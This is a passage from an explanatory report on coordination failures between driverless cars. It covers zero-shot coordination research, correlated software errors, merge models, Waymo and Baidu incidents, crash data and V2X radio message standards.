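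The gap is too large to be chance. Assuming the runs are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 62% to 88% for the specialized pair and 1% to 17% for the ordinary models. But the experiment's design nearly guaranteed that the specialized pair would get in the ambulance's way, because two models that perfectly followed opposite instructions would pull to opposite sides almost every time. The write-up also gives no result for two models that both learned the American rule, so it's hard to tell how much of the failure came from the clash and how much from fine-tuning making the models worse drivers in general.

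Hammond and colleagues describe the experiment as simple and warn that it may not reflect real cases with complex sensors or continuous control. The 77.5% is therefore very weak evidence about real cars. GPT-3.5 was already old when the report came out in February 2025, and models of its kind don't drive any of the robotaxis described earlier. A model that picks one action from a written description also can't notice a moment later that the other car is moving the wrong way, which a real car checks for many times a second.

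The choice of rule is also unrealistic for robotaxis. A company that operates in San Francisco will train its cars on Californian law, whatever it does elsewhere. Clashes are more likely over things the law leaves open, such as who squeezes past a double-parked van first. The underlying problem still applies to robotaxis, though. Two competent drivers with the same goal can block an ambulance if they have learned different conventions, and making each follow its own convention more reliably makes this worse.

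### Why good test results don't carry over

The ability missing in that experiment is called zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a partner one has never met or trained with. In machine learning, a "shot" is an example to learn from. Two robotaxis from different companies need this ability the first time they meet.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the research version of this problem. Developers agree on a learning rule, and each then uses it separately to train a team. They are not allowed to agree on random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in training. Members of separately trained teams then have to work together, a test called cross-play. Policies trained by self-play, in which a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself, often do badly on this test because the copies settle on arbitrary conventions.

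Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that must swerve to avoid each other. One training run happens to settle on left and another on right. Each robot always gets past its training partner, but two robots from different runs choose the same side only half the time and otherwise crash. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found something similar in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each agent trained with a method called SAD coordinated with itself but failed with all the other SAD agents.

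*V*(*X*, *Y*) is the average result when *X* meets *Y*, where 1 is success and 0 is failure. Suppose that when two cars meet in a narrow street, company A's cars always keep to their right and company B's always keep to their left. Then *V*(A, A) and *V*(B, B) are 1. A human driver, H, sees which side the car is heading for and takes the other, so *V*(A, H) and *V*(B, H) are also 1. But *V*(A, B) is 0, because A's right and B's left are the same side of the street and neither car gives way.

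Both companies could therefore report perfect results in tests with people and with their own cars, yet the two companies' cars would still block each other every time they met. The tests with people are especially misleading because the human does all the adjusting.

This is different from games like chess, where self-play works extremely well. Hammond and colleagues explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore train a strong player without knowing who it will face. Games with a shared goal usually have many good solutions and no such guarantee.

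Researchers test driving policies with several kinds of partner. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* tests its policy with copies of itself, replayed human traffic and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, each to check for a different failure. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports no collisions or failed merges in 500 simulated scenarios when the surrounding cars used either its own equilibrium policies or the Intelligent Driver Model. That result is good evidence that a learned policy can handle both copies of itself and cars that follow simple rules, but neither paper tested its policy with one that was trained separately.

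The best counter-evidence comes from *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, which tests whether self-play creates conventions specific to one training seed. It pairs driving policies from different seeds, a test called cross-play, and reports that the gains from its training method, NOMAD, persist. So self-play doesn't have to produce drivers that fail with cars they didn't train with. Roads and traffic may leave less room for arbitrary conventions than Hanabi does, since the geometry often makes one choice the natural one.

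But cars trained from different seeds are less different from each other than cars from different companies are likely to be. Two runs of NOMAD share the same code, reward and network design, and differ only in chance events. A Waymo and a Zoox presumably differ in all three, and in their sensors. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this gap by evaluating how robust zero-shot coordination methods are to implementation details.

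### The same mistake at the same moment

Many human errors are harmless because the other driver makes up for them. If one driver misses a faded stop sign, the other may brake. This works less well if both cars run the same software, because whatever made the first car miss the sign may make the second miss it too.

If each car errs with probability *e*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both err is

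*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*)

If two human drivers each make an error in 1% of encounters, and their errors are independent, both will err in one encounter in 10,000. Two driverless cars with the same error rate, but a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, will both err in about one in 200. A fleet could therefore have half the human error rate and still have more encounters in which nobody corrects the mistake.

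For both cars to make the same mistake at once, they need the same software, or at least the same weakness, and something that triggers it in both. Errors from a gap in the training data are more likely to coincide than errors from a dirty lens or random sensor noise, which are mostly independent.

Two cars can also get into trouble because they drive alike, even when neither makes an ordinary driving mistake. In the dissertation *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Autonomous Driving Highway On-Ramp Merge*, Schester (2023) argues that two vehicles with the same driving style are more likely to collide than two with different styles. If two cars approach a merge side by side, two aggressive ones both accelerate and two defensive ones both slow down, so either pair stays level until the lanes meet. The argument is persuasive when the cars are exactly level, but weaker if one is a few metres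 ahead or if the software behaves differently on a ramp than in the main lane.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that similarity can also help, because AI systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. Cars from the same operator could therefore be the easiest for each other to predict, but they could also be the most likely to fail together.

### Is collision-free merging impossible?

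In the abstract of the dissertation *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schester (2024) writes that earlier work had shown collision-free controllers to be "theoretically impossible in fully decentralized, non-coordinated environments". This appears to rule out collision-free driving for cars that coordinate only by watching each other. The result comes from a conference paper by Schester and Ortiz (2019), *Longitudinal Position Control for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, and the dissertation includes both the result and the reasoning behind it.

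The model is a small grid with two cars, one on a ramp and one in the main lane. In each step, a car advances one block (slowing down), two (keeping its speed) or three (speeding up). It can't stop, because stopping on a highway is dangerous. The lanes join at block 4, which either car can reach in its first move, and the cars collide if they land on the same block. Both cars move at the same time, and neither knows what the other will do.

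If the two cars take turns, the second can see where the first went and pick a different block, so they can always avoid a collision. If they move at the same time, both may speed up and land on block 4. Schester concludes from this that a collision is "unavoidable" if two vehicles are close together and neither knows the other's action, but the argument shows only that a collision is possible. If the cars are level just before the merge and choose at random, three of their nine combinations of moves end in a collision. If one is a block behind, two of the nine do, and the car behind can avoid all risk by advancing only one block.

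The result depends entirely on the assumption that neither car knows the other's action. Suppose that both cars follow a rule under which the ramp car always advances one block and the main-lane car always advances three. They never collide, even though they exchange no messages and don't look at each other. The result therefore shows that nobody can guarantee the cars won't collide without a message, a useful observation or a rule known to both, but it doesn't show that they need radios. At a city junction, cars can avoid a collision without any of these by stopping, but they may then get stuck waiting for each other.

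Schester also argues in the dissertation that the grid game matches real crash statistics, but the match is a coincidence and shouldn't add to anyone's confidence in the model. One version of the game has a collision probability of one in ten million, and Schester derives a similar figure, 1.36 in ten million, from American crash data. The derivation divides the average number of miles between crashes by all the miles driven in a year, which is the same as dividing one by the number of crashes. A country with equally safe roads and twice as much driving would therefore have half the "probability".

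The 2024 paper tests learned controllers in a more realistic simulation instead of the grid. A merging car adjusts its acceleration while other cars pass in the main lane. In training, those cars kept a constant speed, accelerated at random, or used a policy that was itself learning to avoid collisions. The paper compares the results with a table of the starting positions from which even ideal driving ends in a collision. The averages below are calculated from its tables for starts in which the merging car was at most four metres ahead of or behind the nearest traffic car.

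| Ramp length | Ideal driving | Learned, one merging car | Learned, full scene with two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–100 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 m | 0% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 40 m | 22% | 10% | 32% |
| 30 m | 56% | 43% | 58% |
| 20 m | 89% | 85% | 89% |

Schester calls the learned controllers nearly ideal, and that is fair for ramps of 60 metres or more (the paper cites a recommended length of 256 metres). The one exception was the 100-metre ramp in the full scene, where half the runs that started with a 20-metre offset ended in collisions.

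On shorter ramps, the comparison isn't exact. At 40 metres, the controller with one merging car has fewer collisions than ideal driving, which is possible only because the two sets of results come from different tests. The ideal results are for constant values of factors such as initial speed and vehicle length, while the learned results pool different gaps and kinds of traffic. The full-scene results are also clearly worse than ideal at 50 metres, with a collision rate of 60% from one starting position. For the full scene, Schester picked the training snapshot that did best on the standard tests, which makes those results look somewhat better.

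This is consistent with the grid result, because a car that sees its neighbour's speed and position every tenth of a second, and has 60 metres to respond, is much closer to taking turns than to moving blindly. As the ramp gets shorter, cars have less time to respond, and ideal driving fails too.

The study's biggest limitation for understanding how driverless cars meet each other is the choice of traffic it tested. The full-scene results in the table cover only traffic that kept its speed or accelerated at random, not the learned traffic policy, the closest thing in the study to a second driverless car. The tests with one merging car do include that policy, but it had trained alongside the car it was meeting. The simulation also has no steering or sensor noise, and traffic can't change lanes to make room.

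### Are machines easier to deal with than people?

The main counterargument is that driverless cars should be easier to coordinate with than human drivers. They have no driver who might be drunk, texting or angry. The same software tends to respond the same way to the same situation, so its behavior should be easier to learn than that of thousands of different people. Developers also have more reason to make their cars obey traffic law than most people have to obey it themselves, and the law already settles most questions of who goes first.

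*Rules of the Road*, a research project on formal guarantees for autonomous vehicles, also models traffic as cars moving on a grid. It proves that if every car follows the same protocol, no two ever occupy the same point at the same time. Part of the proof is that every car always has a safe backup action available. Schester's grid has no such guarantee because, without a shared protocol, neither car can predict what the other will do. Which model is closer to a real street depends on how much the cars' makers have in common.

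Obeying the law works well for resolving clashing conventions where the law is specific. Two cars that both follow the American rule will pull over to the same side for an ambulance. Obeying the law also keeps two cars from each waiting for the other when the law gives one of them priority and that car takes it, but it doesn't help with the double-parked van. Driverless cars also may not obey the law when they meet each other, so *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* counts missed stop signs, traffic light violations and speeding as well as collisions.

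Predictability helps with the problem of mistaking a machine for a person only if the other car can recognize the machine and has seen enough of its behavior. This is easier within a fleet than between companies, for the reasons given in the previous section. Predictability also doesn't reliably prevent two cars from yielding to each other. If two cautious cars each expect the other to wait, both may go, and if each then expects the other to go again, both wait. Nor does predictability prevent identical mistakes, because software that responds consistently also repeats its errors.

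Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, except when communication requires too many resources or systems must decide in a split second. Cars often have several seconds to coordinate a merge, but two cars that have both just started to move may have much less time.

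## What has happened where driverless cars already meet?

News reports of trouble involving several driverless cars cover different kinds of events. In some, the cars got in each other's way. In others, a single cause, such as a power cut, stopped many cars that would have stopped even on an empty street, or a human driver crashed into two driverless cars that happened to be waiting at the same light. Only the first kind is direct evidence of how driverless cars deal with each other, and most of that evidence comes from bystanders' videos. These videos can show that something happened but not how often, because people rarely post the meetings that go smoothly.

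### Waymo against Waymo

On December 6, 2025, two empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third Waymo coming down the hill couldn't get past. Waymo said the two cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, reports that the company's roadside team had to drive the two cars back to the depot.

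The two cars in what people called a "standoff" had already touched, and they probably stayed put because of that, not because they were waiting for each other. The video starts after the contact, so it doesn't show whether both cars were moving or which one misjudged the gap. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that the incident exposed a weakness in how driverless cars handle one another, because people use eye contact and body language where the cars follow rigid rules. That may be right, but people also bump into each other when they turn around in narrow streets. The aftermath stands out more, because a light touch closed the street until staff came to move the cars.

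A 21-second video from Miami Beach, reported in August 2026, appears to show two driverless cars each yielding to the other. Two Waymos sit motionless at a junction while traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one turns right, and bystanders cheer. Miami New Times said it was unclear when this happened, and Waymo did not immediately comment. The clip doesn't show what either car was waiting for or how long they had been there before filming began.

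Zhou also describes a November 2024 video of a situation like the double-parked van example in the previous section. Two Waymos are stuck behind an Amazon van on a San Francisco street. A third, coming the other way, has stopped while apparently trying to pass the van, and a fourth is stuck behind the third. The cars on each side may have been yielding to those on the other, but the second car in each queue may only have been waiting for the one in front.

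The honking parking lot from the first section is the best-documented case, because Waymo confirmed the cause. ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024) reports that the honking software is meant for situations such as a driver backing out of a parking space without seeing the Waymo behind them. In the lot, the car backing up was usually another Waymo. Each arrival could start several parked cars honking, and heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions.

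A warning honk makes sense when the other driver might not be looking, but a reversing Waymo has presumably already detected the parked cars, so the rule was useless in a lot full of Waymos. The problem was also hard to fix. According to Digital Trends, the cars kept honking after Waymo said it had rolled out a software fix, and a neighbour set up a live stream to prove it. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* says the problem began on July 28 and that there had been at least two software updates by the time of its report.

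Waymos still gather at depots. A few days after the dead-end incident, several of them blocked traffic in both directions in San Francisco's South of Market district because one had trouble getting into a garage, KTVU reports. All of these cases involve cars from the same company, which should be able to predict each other most easily. Public reports of cars from different companies blocking each other are much harder to find, but those cars have also had fewer chances to meet so far.

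### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped at dark traffic signals and in traffic lanes. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the difficulties grew as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

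A fleet can block streets without any car malfunctioning if cars request help faster than staff can answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 cars are on the road and staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If each car needs help once every 90 minutes of driving, about 7 requests arrive each minute (600/90) and staff keep up. If each car needs help every 30 minutes, 20 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows until 300 cars are stuck. It then stops growing because the 300 cars still driving make only 10 requests a minute. Each stuck car waits about 30 minutes (300/10).

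Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Both he and Waymo point to more requests than the staff could handle. But Waymo presented the confirmation checks as a cautious early policy that needed updating for a bigger fleet, whereas Koopman blamed the company for continuing to operate. The calculation supports his view on timing, because taking cars off the road early reduces the number of requests, while waiting too long leaves the company with cars that have already stopped in the street.

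The number of cars that stopped is uncertain. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) says that over 1,500 Waymos stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which could include several by the same car. Wang's version is more plausible, because even eight months later Waymo had only a little over 1,200 cars in the whole San Francisco area, according to the Bloomberg breakdown cited earlier.

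SFCTA says people had to retrieve Waymos manually in at least 63 cases. At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency crews. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymos also blocked fire crews called out to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

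Waymo has been less forthcoming. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January, a Waymo representative told California's robotaxi regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". At a city hearing in March, the company apologized but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has per car. Without the staffing ratio, outsiders can't judge whether the remote staff could keep up in another blackout.

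The cars' problems had a shared cause in the power cut, but the cars also got in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculated that Waymo might lack a good way to sort and assign requests when there are too many. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had since created a kind of triage system.

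The company's other fix uses the operator's link to send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage. Jain told supervisors that Waymo can now do this, so that cars at dark signals don't need to request help. When another outage hit San Francisco's signals on July 18, 2026, Waymo paused part of its service there as a precaution, according to World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論*. Koopman had recommended roughly this kind of pause, but it meant that the July outage didn't fully test the new instructions.

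### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, in central China. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A traffic police officer said 100 or more cars were involved.

The stopped cars' doors could open. But some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Chinese media reported that some were trapped for nearly two hours.

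The police did not say which system had failed, and Baidu did not immediately comment. In July, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) claimed that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, and that this triggered their minimal risk condition, the stopped or otherwise safe state that a driverless car enters when it can't continue. The article also says that several drivers behind the stopped cars ran into them. It doesn't name a source for either claim, and both still need confirmation.

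If the explanation is right, the cars stopped because their designers had programmed them to, and the mistake was to treat a stop in a live traffic lane as safe. For this reason, Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. The remedy would also differ from the one in San Francisco, where requests from Waymo's cars did reach its staff, so more staff would have helped. A larger support team can't help cars that have lost their connection.

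Either way, there is no sign that the Wuhan cars stopped because of one another. A fault in a shared server can stop two cars even when they are several kilometres apart.

### Gridlock after the fireworks

The San Francisco gridlock of July 4, 2026, is harder to classify. More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for a fireworks show on the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in and around the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end. Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted "several" of its vehicles, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). One witness saw about 20 stuck Waymos, and KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports more than 30 in a single parking area.

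Several problems seem to have combined. Many people in the area lost phone service, and if the cars did too, they couldn't have contacted remote assistants. Koopman told ABC7 News that even with a working connection, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Waymo confirmed that some cars ran out of battery in the traffic, but not how many (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks then got stuck in the same traffic, and that some removals took three to four hours.

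Uber, which competes with Waymo for riders, told the city's supervisors that a few blocked roads can affect a whole network when there are few ways in and out. According to Uber's data, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less at nine that evening. This is good evidence of gridlock, but it doesn't show who caused it. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, favours restricting Waymos during major events, but even he called the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things".

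The arrangement of the cars may have made things worse. Gazetteer SF describes Waymos in giant lines and stuck in a roundabout. One passenger told ABC7 News that she saw a row of Waymos without a single normal car, so for a while nearly all the vehicles around there were driverless. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that Waymos sometimes travel in a long line, and that if the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest stop too, though he was describing what firefighters have seen in general, not July 4 in particular. A broken-down human-driven car can also block a narrow road, but the people behind it may find different ways out, while cars with the same software are more likely to get stuck in the same way.

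### The same obstacle, one car after another

On December 11, 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The first Waymo misjudged the path the pickup would take as a tow truck pulled it. After the tow truck left, a second Waymo hit both it and the pickup. Nobody was hurt, and by January 12 Waymo had updated its whole fleet, according to the Russian technology site Ferra.ru's *Самоуправляемые автомобили Waymo дважды столкнулись с одним и тем же грузовиком*.

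The case is a good public example of identical cars making the same mistake, although the two Waymos didn't interfere with each other. The second car appears to have had no useful warning from the first. Waymo could update every car within about a month, but that was too slow to help the second car, which met the same truck minutes later.

In a similar incident in April 2024, six Waymos stalled on a San Francisco freeway ramp and blocked traffic. Human drivers got out and moved traffic cones to get past the Waymos, according to Zhou. The cones may have confused the cars, but this is unconfirmed.

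In the latest case, Waymo paused its San Francisco service on November 18, 2026, after several of its cars blocked junctions during heavy rain, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software but later had to pause service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street. It isn't clear whether the San Francisco cars stopped because they had been made more cautious about water, which would mean the update had replaced one shared error with another.

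### Two Waymos at the wrong traffic light

On November 16, 2026, a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix injured three people, one of them critically. Waymo said a truck going over 80 mph on a 35 mph road hit one of its cars at a traffic light and pushed it into a second Waymo in the next lane, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. The first Waymo also hit the vehicle behind it.

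The exact speed comes from Waymo. Police said only that speed may have been a factor, and their investigation was still open. But the main point doesn't depend on the company's word, because surveillance video from a local business shows a fast-moving truck hitting stopped Waymos, according to *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3*.

A similar crash happened in nearby Tempe on January 18, when a car ran a red light, hit a second car and pushed it into two Waymos. FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested* reports that police arrested the driver who ran the light. The second car's driver had life-threatening injuries, and the only rider in either Waymo reported no injuries.

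Neither crash is evidence of a coordination failure, because to avoid it the Waymos would have had to predict and dodge a fast-moving car that was breaking the law. But a search for crashes involving two driverless cars would find both. They are also much more serious than anything known to have happened between Waymos, so a count that included them could make meetings between driverless cars look dangerous for the wrong reason.

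### How safe are the cars overall?

Waymo estimates that through the end of 2025 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The reduction varies by city. In Phoenix, Waymo counted 0.58 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 1.98 for its human benchmark, about 70% fewer, according to *Data* (2026).

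In the latest release, from September 2026, Waymo reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, against 11 expected for human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if Waymo's cars had such crashes at the human rate, the chance of having none would be *e*⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 60,000. Zero crashes is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 27% of the human one.

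That calculation relies on Waymo's estimate of 11. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at UC Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that driverless cars are probably quite a bit safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies are currently allowed to run them. Skeptics quoted there say companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents.

The best outside check is Understanding AI's review of 78 crashes between August 15, 2025, and March 16, 2026. Each involved a driverless Waymo and injured someone or set off an airbag. The reviewers estimate that Waymo's cars drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

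| What happened | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

In half of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or a traffic light. Understanding AI concludes that Waymo could probably not have prevented most of the 78 crashes, and that the pattern fits the company's safety claims. Understanding AI interpreted the crashes independently, but it relied on descriptions from Waymo's own reports to the federal government.

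Police reports, which Waymo doesn't write, give similar results. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) quotes an investigation by the broadcaster AZ Family, which collected police reports on 71 Waymo crashes in the Phoenix area. Officers found the Waymo not at fault in 87% of them and at fault in 13%. The investigation left out cases in which a confused Waymo caused others to crash but wasn't hit itself, though it found at least one.

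Understanding AI's review describes a crash in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't ready for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The Waymo stopped in the right lane just after an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The reviewers found that when Waymos did contribute to a crash, the error was almost always too much caution.

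Driverless cars may have trouble with each other for the same reason, but most of it won't appear in these crash figures, which don't include standoffs without contact or a queue of stalled cars that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's cars could therefore be much safer than human drivers, as the evidence suggests, and still coordinate badly with each other. Frequent serious crashes between Waymos would have shown up in the totals, though, so the safety record does limit how dangerous those meetings can have been so far.

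### What the crash data leave out

American operators must report crashes involving their automated driving systems to NHTSA. According to Zhou, a journalist, Waymo reported over 1,400 from July 2021 to mid-November 2025, but the public data apparently doesn't distinguish collisions with other driverless cars from collisions with human-driven vehicles. Zhou's reading of the data needs checking against NHTSA's reporting form.

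Other findings are compatible with it. The Los Angeles Times breaks down this year's 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County, using a dashboard that Raifman and his colleagues built from government data. Of these crashes, 149 involved a passenger vehicle, 11 a heavy truck and two a first-responder vehicle. Another Waymo would presumably count as a passenger vehicle. The public versions of the reports also omit locations and other details, and Understanding AI says Tesla redacts almost everything important.

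Researchers could find some of the missing cases by matching reports. If a Waymo hit a Zoox, both companies should have to file, so two reports with the same date, city and description would suggest the same collision. Matching would be harder if both cars belonged to one company, because its reports might describe the other car only as a passenger vehicle. It would be simpler for NHTSA to publish whether an automated system was driving the other vehicle.

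The 78 serious crashes can't supply the missing evidence. None of those that Understanding AI describes individually is a collision between two driverless cars, but the review doesn't classify crashes by whether the other vehicle was driverless. Even a confirmed count of zero would be weak evidence that driverless cars are less likely to crash with each other than with other vehicles. If 2% of the vehicles a Waymo encounters were driverless, and they were as likely as any other vehicle to crash with it, the expected number among 78 crashes would be about 1.6, with a 21% chance of seeing none.

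A count of crashes would still need a count of meetings to go with it. The risk of meeting another driverless car, compared with the average encounter, is

(share of crashes that are with driverless cars) / (share of encounters that are with driverless cars)

Suppose 1% of Waymo's crashes were with other driverless cars. Meeting one would be half as risky as the average encounter if those cars made up 2% of Waymo's encounters, but four times as risky if they made up 0.25%. Waymo could estimate both shares from its own recordings, because it knows where all its cars were and what their sensors detected. It could also count how often two of its cars stopped for each other and for how long, which no crash database would capture.

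## What do cars send each other by radio?

Two Waymos stuck on either side of a double-parked van could, in principle, settle who goes first with a short radio message. Suitable radios have existed for more than a decade, but cars mostly use them to report their position and motion. Messages that let cars negotiate are newer, and most work on them is still in standards documents and simulations.

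### Two radios that can't hear each other

Cars can use either of two direct radio links, both in the 5.9 GHz band. With either link, a car broadcasts to everyone in range without first setting up a connection and digitally signs its messages so that receivers can check them, according to *Connected and Automated Vehicles Investment and Smart Infrastructure in Tennessee Part 3* (2023).

The older link is a form of Wi-Fi. Americans call it DSRC, for dedicated short-range communications, and Europeans call their version ITS-G5. *Link Level Performance Comparison of C-V2X and ITS-G5 for Vehicular Channel Models* (2020) explains that the link runs an ordinary Wi-Fi standard at half speed. Each channel is 10 MHz wide instead of 20, and each symbol lasts twice as long, which helps the signal work when cars are moving fast.

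The newer link, C-V2X (cellular V2X), comes from the mobile phone industry, which added it to the 4G standard in 2016. Its direct mode, called sidelink, can work without a phone mast. In the version called Mode 4, the cars organize the channel themselves.

The two links differ most in how cars share the channel. A DSRC car listens first, and if the channel is busy, it waits a short random time before trying again. A Mode 4 car picks its own repeating slot. It also announces how often it will transmit and how long it will probably keep the slot, so that other cars can avoid that slot (*A Controller for Network-Assisted CACC based Platooning*, 2019).

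Both methods can fail. Two DSRC cars that are out of range of each other may transmit at once, and a car between them may then receive neither message. If two C-V2X cars happen to pick the same slot, their transmissions will keep clashing until one of them picks another, which can take a second or so. Until then, neither can receive the other's messages, because the radio can't receive while it is transmitting.

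On a quiet channel, both links are fast. ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a study to prepare for a European standard, puts the delay over a local radio network at a few milliseconds. A C-V2X message may also have to wait for its sender's next slot. Range is harder to compare because it depends on the antennas, the transmission power and any obstacles between the cars. Either link can usually reach a few hundred metres in the open. At 100 km/h, a car takes about 11 seconds to cover 300 metres, so a message can arrive well before the car does.

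The two links can carry the same messages, according to the Tennessee report for American messages and *A Discrete-Time Markov Chain Based Comparison of the MAC Layer Performance* (2019) for European ones. But a car with only one kind of radio can't decode messages sent by the other. If half of all equipped cars had DSRC, the other half had C-V2X and none had both, equipped cars that met at random could exchange messages only half the time. 4G sidelink radios can't decode the 5G sidelink either. Governments have chosen different links, partly through how they allocate spectrum.

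### What the messages say

In the United States, the main message cars send is the basic safety message, or BSM. SAE's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), which engineers call J2735, says that a car typically broadcasts it ten times a second. The message has an optional part and a compulsory part, which includes the car's speed. Kitt, a software library for building these messages, also lists a temporary ID and the car's position (and how accurate it is), heading, steering angle, acceleration, brake status and size as compulsory.

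The European counterpart, the cooperative awareness message (CAM), also contains the sender's position, movement and basic attributes, according to *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-Assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2021). A car sends one to ten CAMs a second, with more when its movement is changing quickly.

These messages describe only what the sender is doing now, so they commit it to very little. The required part of a BSM doesn't include the car's planned path or whether a person or software is driving. ETSI suggests that the CAM may need to show when a car is in fully automated mode. That would help Car M at the merge, because its best choice can depend on whether Car L has a human driver.

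A second kind of message lists objects that the sender has detected, such as a cyclist or a car without a radio. SAE calls it the sensor data sharing message, and ETSI calls its version the collective perception message. These messages allow cooperative perception, in which vehicles combine their sensor data so that each knows about objects it can't detect itself. They are especially useful while few cars have radios, because one car with a radio can report many without. But the sender is now describing other objects, and it can be wrong about them.

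Only the third kind, the manoeuvre coordination message, deals with what cars will do next. The American version can carry a request and the replies to it. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) describes the message's main fields. A request lists the vehicles involved and gives the negotiation an ID, because a car may be in several negotiations at once. It also breaks the manoeuvre into steps and specifies which vehicle will perform each step and which piece of road that vehicle will occupy.

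| Message | What it describes | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic safety message (SAE) | The sender now | In J2735, September 2024 edition |
| Cooperative awareness message (ETSI) | The sender now | Published; ETSI has studied additions for automated cars |
| Sensor data sharing (SAE), collective perception (ETSI) | Other road users now | SAE's version is in J2735; ETSI has a separate service for its own |
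| Maneuver sharing and coordinating (SAE) | Planned and requested manoeuvres, with replies | First edition of J3186, March 2023 |
| Manoeuvre coordination (ETSI) | Planned and requested paths, with replies | TS 103 561, in progress in 2026 |

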